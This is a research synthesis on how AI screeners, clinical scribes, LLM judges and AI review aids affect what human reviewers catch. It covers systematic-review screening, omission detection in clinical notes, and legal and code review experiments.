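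The largest group, 36 by their table, came from a model reading a topic into the abstract or misapplying the criteria. In one review of AI used for testing software, both models included papers on testing AI systems, although the criteria explained the difference. Another 23 involved papers that touched on the topic but were not about it, and 19 depended on how broadly a term was defined. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry. In 13 cases the abstract lacked the information needed to decide. For example, a paper on hackathons mentioned time pressure, the subject of the review, only in a vague sentence about results. Both models rejected it, while the human screeners kept it to check the full text.

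Four of the losses came from the review's set-up, in which meeting either of two criteria was enough, but the models sometimes required both. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend asking about each criterion separately and combining the answers in ordinary code. They also suggest running several models and studying the cases where they differ. They have not tested how much these changes help, and studying disagreements would not expose a mistake that all the models make.

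The rule for combining models' answers can matter more than which models are used. In one of the six reviews, including a paper whenever either of two models marked it for inclusion would have let through 228 of 445 papers, with a kappa of 0.13. Requiring three models to agree cut this to 43, with a kappa of 0.77. The human judge chose 33.

Skipping the abstract stage is another way to avoid its errors. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), one model screened abstracts and then full texts with a recall of 0.81. Recall rose to 0.92 when people screened the abstracts. When the model read every full text instead, recall was 0.89, but the run took 2.3 times as long and the cost of converting the files to text rose from $37 to $303.

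### Whether screeners follow the model

Some tools show the model's answer to the person screening. AISysRev (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2026) puts each model's decision and probability beside the abstract. Kataoka and colleagues' plugin has a switch that hides reviewers' decisions from one another, but the model's decision stays visible. Having two people screen the same abstracts is useful because their errors are partly independent, and showing both of them the same suggestion may remove that independence.

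There is little evidence on whether using an AI tool affects how screeners work. Huotala and colleagues leave a comparison of screeners with and without the tool to future work. The closest randomised experiment is reported in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019). It gave reviewers machine suggestions when they judged the quality of trials, not when they selected them, and it set out to measure time and usability.

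In a related task, *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) asked annotators to pick the most important references in a research article, then showed them a model's picks. Annotators said they would add at least one of the model's suggestions in about 78% of cases, but said they had overlooked something important in only about 21%. The paper warns that some of the changes may reflect anchoring, and it scores the model only against the choices people made before seeing its picks. Mäntylä and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they attributed four lost papers to human error because people changed their minds after reading a model's rationale. All four may well be real misses, but, like the Redgrave expert, these people had seen the argument for changing their answers before they changed them.

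### What Cochrane and its sister bodies allow

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, has used machine learning to identify randomised trials since 2016. In October 2025 it issued a joint position with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which publish reviews on social policy, health care and the environment. Under this position, set out by Flemyng and colleagues, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour of the review. They must keep human oversight, remain responsible for the result and report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including its version, its purpose and the evidence that it suits the review.

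The statement gives no minimum recall. Cochrane said in mid-2025 that there was no consensus on how accurate an AI tool has to be, and pointed out that people are rarely 100% accurate either.

Cochrane's rapid reviews group gives more specific guidance for rapid reviews, which often use only one screener. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) tell review authors not to fully automate any step, and encourage them to have an AI tool re-examine the abstracts that a lone screener has excluded. This use has the clearest benefit because the model can only add studies, and a person checks each one. Letting two models reject a record without human review is hard to reconcile with the rule against full automation, but Hilkenmeier and colleagues argue that their calibration sample and the human decisions on split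 votes provide the oversight.

Ranking tools have a similar problem, because everything below the stopping point goes unread. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined reviews from Cochrane, Campbell and the environmental group, 96 of which had excluded records automatically. Of these, 57 did not state their stopping rule, and only seven discussed the risk of bias or other limitations. All the environmental reviews stated their rule, but about 70% of Cochrane's did not.

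## Clinical notes: finding facts that are missing

An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. It works as a filter because only part of what the doctor and patient say reaches the note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. A microphone records the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript, and a language model drafts the note. The clinician then reviews and approves the draft, and it enters the patient's record. Systematic reviewers can go back to the abstracts a filter rejected, but some scribes delete the recording and transcript, so a clinician may have only memory to check the note against.

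Regulators rely heavily on the clinician's review. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check does not count as a medical device, and that classification depends on the check. Some developers add a second model, often called an LLM judge, to compare the note with the transcript and flag problems. Both the clinician and the second model have to notice facts established in the conversation but missing from the note.

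### An audit of three products

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and audited the 565 resulting notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. British clinicians talked to actors in 57 of them, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers scripted the other 40.

A model searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else, and proposed 13,678 errors. It rated 5,898 important enough to pass on. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, with instructions to reject it if they could at all defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, and many of the errors were invented names, sexes or dates,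 details that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding these errors, the figure is 24.8%.

The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one case the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription without the patient's allergy status. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The third product often left out the diagnosis. One of its notes included advice for gastroenteritis but did not record that the doctor had told the patient this was the likely cause.

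Missing facts made up 23% of the findings and occurred in 87 notes (15.4%). In earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox and colleagues attribute much of this gap to their own strict procedure. The panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. A model can check a proposed fabrication against the transcript, but to identify an omission it has to judge whether the fact belonged in the note. The panel also rejected omissions when the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which accounted for 10 of the 40 rejections that the researchers re-examined.

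The error rate depends heavily on the standard the panel applies. For 115 of the notes, one of the panel's models reviewed the same proposed errors again under a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% under the full panel to 96.5%. A buyer who compares two vendors' error rates therefore learns little unless both used the same instructions.

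Two clinicians also checked samples without knowing the panel's decisions. They judged 32 of the 33 errors the panel had accepted to be genuine, along with all 13 in their samples that it had rejected. The panel may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were asked to check. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations. They work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, but they have published their prompts and verdicts so that others can repeat the audit. The audit did not include notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so it cannot show whether scribes make more errors than the people they replace.

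### Building a note with a known gap

To test whether a checking model can find a missing fact, researchers need notes in which they know a fact is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, first considered using the notes that clinicians had written for two public sets of consultations. They compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts, and all 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one set and 7.1 in the other. They therefore built their own answer key:

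1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that a complete note must contain, each with a supporting quotation.
2. Three further model checks test whether the transcript supports each fact, whether the fact matters and whether anything came from outside the transcript. The researchers discard lists that still have serious faults after one revision.
3. A model repairs the existing note against the list, which produces a "clean" note.
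4. The researchers locate every place where the clean note states a given fact.
5. They remove the fact, either completely or leaving some trace, and models from different developers confirm that the deletion worked and that the note still reads naturally.

Removing a fact was hard because clinical notes often repeat information. Of the 1,791 listed facts that the clean notes contained, 32% appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed the final check, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

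The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing a single error. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 something was added or altered. The researchers set aside five of the 298 because they had used those consultations in earlier work. Of the remaining 293 copies, 150 had lost the fact completely, 86 kept part of it, and 57 still stated it in full elsewhere in the note.

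They tested eight versions of a checking model. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked only if the transcript supported the note or also if anything important was missing, whether the model answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

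A model that guesses gets 0.5. One version scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the pairs with a missing fact and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so its result was 0.27 + 0.315, or 0.585.

The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing facts. The version that checked only support and gave a single yes-or-no answer scored exactly 0.50 on missing facts. A Gemini model given two of the same prompts showed a similar gap, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on missing facts.

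Paired discrimination overstates how well a filter would work in a clinic, because a clinic has only one version of each note. On single notes, the two filter versions that asked a yes-or-no question about completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones. The versions that gave scores flagged few notes of either kind. The Gemini model did better when asked for a score. It caught 20% of the notes with a missing fact, with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

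### Why "is anything missing?" is hard to check

A checking model can check an invented drug in a note against the transcript. If the note leaves out an allergy, there is no text to check, so the model has to work out what should be there before it can detect the gap. Asking it "is anything missing?" doesn't give it a place to start.

Harvey Fu and colleagues had found the same weakness outside medicine. Their 2025 test, AbsenceBench, gave models an original document and an edited copy. As Fox and colleagues recount, the models identified insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Fu and colleagues attribute this to how transformers, the networks behind these models, process text. A transformer matches each position in the text against the others, and a deleted sentence leaves no position to match. When the researchers marked each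 deletion, the models recovered much of the loss. Someone checking a clinical note can't add such markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

Changing the wording of the prompt helped only a little. Composo's original checking prompt, which included the line "Omissions are NOT errors", caught 16.4% of the notes with a missing fact. The figure was 13.1% with that line deleted and 25.6% when the prompt instead told the model to report important omissions. All three versions wrongly flagged 12.1% of the complete notes.

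The researchers then used an optimiser called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. None of its gains held up on new consultations. The winning prompt from an early run told the model to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the test settings allowed the model almost no reasoning before its answer, so it could not do this.

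### Checking fact by fact

The remedy is to replace one question about the whole note with a separate question about each fact. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
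3. A checking model looks for each remaining fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. A second check, which must quote the note, re-examines the facts marked absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step matters because averaging the results would hide a missing fact. With about 38 facts on the list, one missing fact lowers the average by less than three points, and the averages for complete notes already vary by about that much. On the same verdicts, with the same 2.1% false-alarm rate, the rule caught 20.6% of the notes with a missing fact, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%.

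Asking about each fact separately also helped more than the list alone. When the researchers gave an ordinary checking model the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on missing facts rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The simpler form of the pipeline, which asks about each fact without grading it, reached 0.79 on the same notes.

Their other method uses the optimiser's early prompt, with enough reasoning for the model to follow its instruction. In a single call, the model lists and checks the facts and scores the note out of ten. The researchers ran the prompt three times and flagged any note that scored below ten in at least two runs. The table compares both methods with two of the original eight versions on the same benchmark notes.

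| Method | Paired result, added or altered content | Paired result, missing facts | Notes with a missing fact that it caught | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, score, eight answers | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Open question, yes or no, eight answers | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

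The single prompt caught more and cost about five cents a note, a tenth of the pipeline's price. But it returns only a number, so the clinician has to reread the whole note to find the problem. The pipeline names the missing fact, for example a clindamycin allergy, and quotes the transcript. The pipeline is weak at detecting invented content, because adding a false statement to a note does not remove any of the facts on the list. A hospital that used it would need another model to check for invented statements.

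Both methods still miss most of the notes with a missing fact. Suppose 154 of a clinic's 1,000 notes lack a fact, the rate in the audit. The pipeline would flag about 61 notes, 38 of them correctly, and miss 116 of the 154. The elusion rate, the share of unflagged notes that lack a fact, would be 12.4%, compared with 15.4% if the clinic flagged notes at random. The single prompt would flag about 110 notes, 57 of them correctly, for an elusion rate of 10.9%. With either method, a clinician would be wrong to relax because a note had no flag.

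The pipeline also repeats the steps that built the benchmark, so the test may favour it. The researchers counter that a crude fact-checking recipe with different prompts ranked pairs with a missing fact about as well. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best open-question version disagreed, and he sided with the pipeline every time. He was a co-author but did not know which verdict came from which method.

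Results on real scribe output are more persuasive but less clear-cut. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from the audit, of which 87 had a verified missing fact and 174 had no verified error. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a missing fact and 22.4% of those with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions, since the audit's panel was strict and the pipeline found about twice as many absent facts per note as in the benchmark. When the researchers lowered the single prompt's cut-off, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a missing fact, with a 5.2% false-alarm rate. They did not adjust the pipeline. The pipeline correctly flagged 45 notes, and in 34 of them it named the same missing fact as the panel, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

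These results come from one GPT model and one Gemini model that are no longer the newest, and stronger ones may do better. A clinic that adopts either method will still need to set its threshold using its own notes, so someone must first determine which of those notes are complete.

### Facts that survive in the wrong place

Neither method worked on the 57 notes that still stated the removed fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of them. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate on complete notes. For example, a note might record a drug allergy both under "Allergies" and in the plan. If the entry under "Allergies" is removed and the model is asked whether the note contains the allergy, it finds the allergy in the plan and answers yes.

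The answer is arguably right, since the note does contain the fact. In 37 of the 61 such cases across the whole benchmark, the remaining mention was in the assessment or plan, where someone reading to the end would find it. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the deleted mention. A pharmacist who checks only the allergy section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately so that the software can report a fact in the wrong place, but they have not tested this.

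The Gemini model was somewhat sensitive to these cases when it did the pipeline's checking, with a paired result of 0.64. The rule for flagging notes still caught none of them, because it counts a fact as missing only if it appears nowhere in the note.

### Physicians and planted errors

If checking models miss most omissions, the clinician who signs the note has to catch the rest. The closest experiment used patient messages rather than consultation notes. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 simulated patient messages using AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either wrong facts or potentially harmful omissions.

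In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed two-thirds of the errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 35–45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited and that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each one. For each faulty draft, about four to eight physicians therefore changed something but left the error in place, so edits are poor evidence that someone has checked a draft. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe to use.

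The experiment may overstate how often faulty drafts reach patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used only 12% to 20% of drafts in three initial deployments, and in one of these only 2.6% went out with little or no editing. But a draft reply is easier to ignore than a draft note, because a clinician who ignores a draft note has to write the whole note.

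Fox and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that people, unlike the models, do not find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. Physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The comparison rests on only four faulty drafts, too few to reveal a small difference. It also does not show whether people would do better with the source in front of them. In another study Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions.

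Other evidence suggests that people do find omissions harder. O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard to identify, and in Skitka's flight simulator study, warning participants did not reduce their omission errors. None of these studies measured what clinicians catch in a note about a patient they have just seen. The clinician's memory of the conversation should help, at least if they review the note soon afterwards.

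Studies of scribes in use describe how clinicians review notes, but they don't measure how much clinicians overlook. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed 200 edited notes from one California health system. Clinicians made 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements, so they do add material missing from the drafts. The sample included only edited notes, so it doesn't show how many were left unchanged. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 41% said they correct nearly all their notes and 16% said they correct 10% or fewer. Some physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* admitted they trusted the tool more than they should. One assumed it accurately recorded consultations in languages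 the physician did not speak.

### What people leave out

A missing fact counts against a scribe only if a clinician would have recorded it. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested this at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then wrote them again by editing AI drafts. The researchers found six drafts that left something out. Of the 36 notes the physicians had written by hand for those six cases, 21 (58%) left out the same item.

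Song and colleagues take this to mean that the missing items mattered little. That may be true of some, but 15 of the 36 notes included the item, so physicians often thought it worth recording. Still, the result is a useful check on the benchmark, whose fact lists set a stricter standard than most clinicians would. O'Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians but added more irrelevant or invented material. They also cite a nursing study in which half of the patient problems that nurses discussed were never recorded.

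In the Seoul study, the AI drafts also scored higher for completeness than handwritten notes when three independent physicians rated them without knowing how each note had been written. Out of five, the unedited drafts averaged 4.34, the edited drafts 4.23 and the handwritten notes 4.03. Editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete. Editing a draft took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing a note by hand, but the physicians doing the editing had written up the same cases by hand at least an hour earlier, which probably made them faster.

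One draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the least experienced one left it in. The researchers do not report whether anyone restored the six missing items when editing the drafts, although they could tell from the edited notes.

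## Legal complaints and code: where reviewers look after the machine has read first

The Seoul physicians edited text that a model had written, whereas lawyers and programmers often get the whole original document, in which software has marked passages. The unmarked passages act as an unflagged set, but they stay on the screen, and the reader can study, skim or skip them. In one controlled experiment, law students who read legal complaints with machine highlighting worked about 30% faster, with no measured loss of quality. In another, professional developers who began with a machine's review of some code saved no time, and their comments clustered where the machine had already commented.

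### Highlighted complaints

A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 students from nine US law schools three complaints, about race discrimination at work, fraud within a property company and a debt collector's conduct. They randomly assigned each student to see the complaints with highlighting, with a one-sentence summary, with both or with neither.

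The summaries and highlighting came from a model that Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, uses to help its editors summarise new lawsuits. The model gives each word a weight for its influence on the summary, and the screen shades heavier words a darker blue. Nobody had trained the model to guide readers. Each student answered 20 multiple-choice questions shown beside the complaint. Some questions were about a simple fact, such as the state where a company held its licence, and others were about a legal point, such as why a transfer of ownership was invalid.

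Students with highlighting alone took 941 seconds on average, compared with 1,338 for those without AI. The summary alone made no difference. Students who had both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone.

Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups. The researchers' test for equal accuracy allowed a gap of about seven points, a little more than one question in 20. They also asked the students whether the plaintiff should win and why. The groups did not differ in their ratings, the length or reading level of their explanations, how much wording they copied from the complaint, or whether they scrolled to the end.

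### What lay outside the highlighting

Nobody rated the accuracy of the highlighting itself. Two attorneys rated the model's summaries of 100 complaints, and the researchers chose from the 58 complaints whose summaries both attorneys thought fit to publish. A good summary suggests sensible highlighting, but the shading shows only which words shaped the one-sentence summary, so it can miss words that matter in the case. If the summary is about race discrimination, a paragraph that reveals a missed deadline may go unshaded.

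The students' answers are some evidence that those with highlighting did not neglect unshaded text. Research assistants wrote the questions without knowing that any highlighting existed, so the correct answers did not have to be in shaded text. Students with highlighting did no better on the questions whose answers the model had shaded, and the pattern of right and wrong answers to each question was the same in all four groups. The evidence is weak for any single question because each group had only about 50 students. A comparison of two groups that size would miss a fall from 86% to 70% correct on one question about half the time.

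The questions also told students what to look for. A student who needed a company's state of registration could keep reading until they found it. The experiment included no planted problems outside the questions, so it could not measure how often highlighting causes readers to miss something they weren't asked to find.

Scrolling data support the view that highlighting did not redirect attention, though with a similar limit. In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (2023), where XAI means explainable AI, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues report which lines were on each student's screen, second by second. Students with a summary and highlighting divided their time among the parts of each complaint in the same proportions as students with a summary alone. But a screen holds many lines, and scrolling data cannot show whether a student read the pale ones. This analysis also left out the students with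 highlighting alone, who had gained the most speed.

An earlier pilot of the same tool shows how a reader can misread unshaded text. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, timed two experienced editors as they corrected the model's summaries. Highlighting cut the median time per case from 148 seconds to 83. One editor saw only light shading and no injuries, and felt confident that the complaint alleged none. But complaints could run to 100 pages, and the model read only about the first 4,800 words, perhaps 15 to 20 double-spaced pages, so nothing after that could be shaded. Nielsen and her colleagues avoided this risk in their experiment by excluding complaints longer than the model could read, but it remains in ordinary use.

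### Developers who start from a machine's review

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's code and comments on its problems before the team adopts it. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. The problems ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors. The researchers then collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' experience. The developer worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) in another third, and started from a review that covered every planted problem in the last third. The researchers wrote this last review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it and told the developers it was automatically generated.

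| | Alone | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's points. Their reviews were longer and reported more problems, but not more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra problems that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra problems averaged 1.6. The results show neither a gain nor a fall in the number of severe problems found with ChatGPT's help, although a sentence in the paper's conclusion could be taken to mean that reviewers found fewer. Even this result is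 uncertain, with 24 reviews per group. By the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT's help could have halved the odds of finding a planted problem or doubled them.

ChatGPT's reviews had covered 42% of the planted problems on average, and none of the four in a Python stopwatch program. The developers who used these reviews ended up covering about 50%, so they seem to have found only about one in seven of the problems that ChatGPT had missed. Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's comments biased the developers. That is plausible, but ChatGPT probably caught the easier problems, and unaided developers would often have missed the harder ones too. A fair test would compare developers with and without the reviews on the problems ChatGPT missed, but the published averages do not allow this.

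The figures for different lines need similar care. Developers who kept the same supplied comments were bound to comment on some of the same lines, even if each of them also searched the rest of the program. Comments record what a reviewer chose to report, and the experiment did not track eye movements.

The overlap still matters if a team relies on several reviewers. If two people work alone and each independently finds half of the problems, together they find 75%. If both instead start from the same machine review, which covers 42% of the problems, and each finds one in seven of the rest, together they find only about 57%. Teams that give every reviewer the same machine output can lose much of the benefit of a second reader, as with two abstract screeners who see the same suggestion.

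### What the complete review separates

The complete review covered every planted problem, which helps separate the effect of a machine going first from the effect of what it misses. Developers who received this review still took at least as long as those who worked alone. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for unaided reviewers, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The lack of any time saving therefore comes from checking someone else's findings in programs short enough to read in full, rather than from ChatGPT's mistakes.

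A complete review also did not stop developers from searching. On average, they kept all four problems it supplied and added between five and six of their own. Unaided developers found about half of the planted problems and also reported between five and six others.

Developers missed planted problems, by contrast, only when the machine's review had gaps. It is unclear whether the machine's comments made those gaps worse. Developers with the complete review had no unmarked planted problems to miss, and developers with ChatGPT's review had no control over which problems it left out. The experiment had no group that received a good review with a few known points removed.

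GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the 42% is weak evidence of how many of these problems a newer model would catch. The extra time spent on checking may have changed less, since the complete review was already better on the planted problems than any model could be.

### A label can hold attention too

Telling a reader that a machine wrote a passage also marks that passage. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

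Participants looked longer at labelled passages, by a negligible amount for very short ones but by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. Their eye movements, which get shorter when people read more closely, did not change in length. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more carefully, and 20 of the 32 said they had judged all the code by the same standards. Neither account quite matches the recordings, so reviewers' own reports are poor evidence of how carefully they read.

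Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Participants had at most ten minutes per file, so extra seconds on a labelled passage could have left less time for the others, which would matter if the fault was in one of them.

The order in which files are listed can also direct reviewers' attention, even without AI. Tufano and colleagues recount an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. They also describe evidence that earlier comments can improve a search as well as narrow it. In an experiment with 85 people, seeing others' comments helped reviewers find particular kinds of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

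### Before, after or on request

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before they see the machine's. This keeps their reading independent but saves no time.

Developers may prefer to see the AI's review first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected cars, each review two real code changes. For one, an AI assistant gave a summary and a list of concerns at the start. For the other, it responded only to the developer's questions. The developers generally preferred the review up front, particularly for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well.

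One developer worried about missing something else "because I would focus on those improvements a lot", and proposed starting with a summary, looking for problems alone and then asking the assistant whether any remained. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues studied developers' experiences and preferences and did not count the defects that each method found. Their results still suggest a difficulty, because developers most wanted the assistant to go first when they knew the code least, which is also when they are least able to notice what it missed.

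Hiding a machine's output by default can stop it from slowing reviewers down. Meta tested a tool that wrote a code fix for each reviewer comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviewers who saw these fixes took longer because they felt responsible for checking them. The team then collapsed the fixes by default, so reviewers had to click to read them, and a second trial found no slowdown. The fixes were meant for the code's author, so reviewers lost little by ignoring them. Collapsing a list of possible defects would also save time, but some reviewers would never open it.

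### Newer tests on legal text

The closest successor to the highlighting experiment is a study of debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that judges whether each requirement is met and quotes the pages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases averaging about 55 pages. Half the students had the assistant, and all of them worked through the same list of seven requirements.

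Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster per requirement. The published precision and recall figures allow a fuller count:

| Across the five requirements that had defects | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Recall | 75% | 84% |
| Valid items wrongly rejected | 128 | 70 |

These counts include each case once for every student who reviewed it. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer wrong rejections, and six of the eight extra defects concerned one requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint. Students with the assistant found one fewer defect involving the debtor's address. The time limit may also have helped the assisted group, because the software marked anything unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, and slower students were more likely to run out of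 time.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But on the items it got wrong, students who had seen its answer tended to do slightly worse than unaided students, so some reliance on wrong answers remained. The assisted students were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though by margins too small to rule out chance. Worledge and colleagues believe theirs may be the first study to show clear gains in both speed and accuracy when people use AI on a legal task.

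Unlike highlighting, the assistant gives an answer for every requirement, so a student can't take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The assistant can still give a wrong answer if the relevant page is not among the four or ten that its search retrieves. Neither group had to look for defects outside the list.

Contract review has been tested much less. *ContraVis* (2026) describes a tool that points out clauses that may contradict each other. In its evaluation, three lawyers from a Brazilian firm each used the tool for about half an hour and discussed, among other things, a planted conflict over late fees and bounced cheques. Because the tool showed them possible conflicts to judge, the sessions could not reveal whether they would have found this one unaided or missed another that the tool had not shown. Interviews in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) suggest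 why that matters. One of the legal experts who tried a display that greys out less important words said it was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading".

### Why the results differ

Task design is a more likely explanation than expertise for the difference between the two main experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and the evidence was weaker when specialists did realistic versions of their own work. If that pattern held here, the experienced developers should have been less influenced by the machine than the students were.

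| Experiment | Reader's task | What the machine gave | Planted problems it left unmarked | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues, highlighting alone | Answer 20 set questions | Shaded words | None planted | 30% less | Same |
| Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT's review | Find any problem | Written comments | 58% | No saving | Same share found |
| Tufano and colleagues, complete review | Find any problem | Written comments | None | No saving | All found |
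| Worledge and colleagues | Check seven requirements | A cited answer to each | Not applicable, since it answered every item | 26% less | Better |

The AI saves reviewers time when checking its answer is quicker than finding one themselves. A student can confirm a quoted date of last payment in seconds, but finding it may mean searching 55 pages. In the debt cases, students saved about 30% or more of their time on the four requirements that sent them through several pages for particular facts. The savings were small and uncertain for one requirement that involved a narrow search and another that needed more reasoning. Checking a comment on code means understanding the code, which is most of the work of reviewing it. The AI could also save the developers little searching, because they could read a whole program in well under an hour. On a 300-page contract it could save more, but there would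 also be more unmarked text for a hurried reader to skip.

Quality depends on how many problems the machine marks and on how well people search the rest. If readers keep every correct mark:

share found = m + (1 − m) × u

Here m is the share of problems that the machine marks, and u is the share of unmarked problems that readers find. The table compares two values of each. An unaided reader, as in the code experiment, finds 50% of the problems.

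| Problems marked (m) | Unmarked problems found (u) | All problems found |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 14% | 50% |
| 42% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 14% | 91% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% |

The developers with ChatGPT's review match the top row. If they had found unmarked problems as often as an unaided reader finds problems in general, they would have found 71% overall. Missing more of the unmarked problems can cancel the whole benefit of a weak machine, whether reviewers miss them because the marks are distracting or because those problems are harder. With a machine that marks 90% of the problems, the same weakness lowers the result by only four points. This is a reason to expect better results from current models, as long as the unmarked 10% does not contain the most serious problems.

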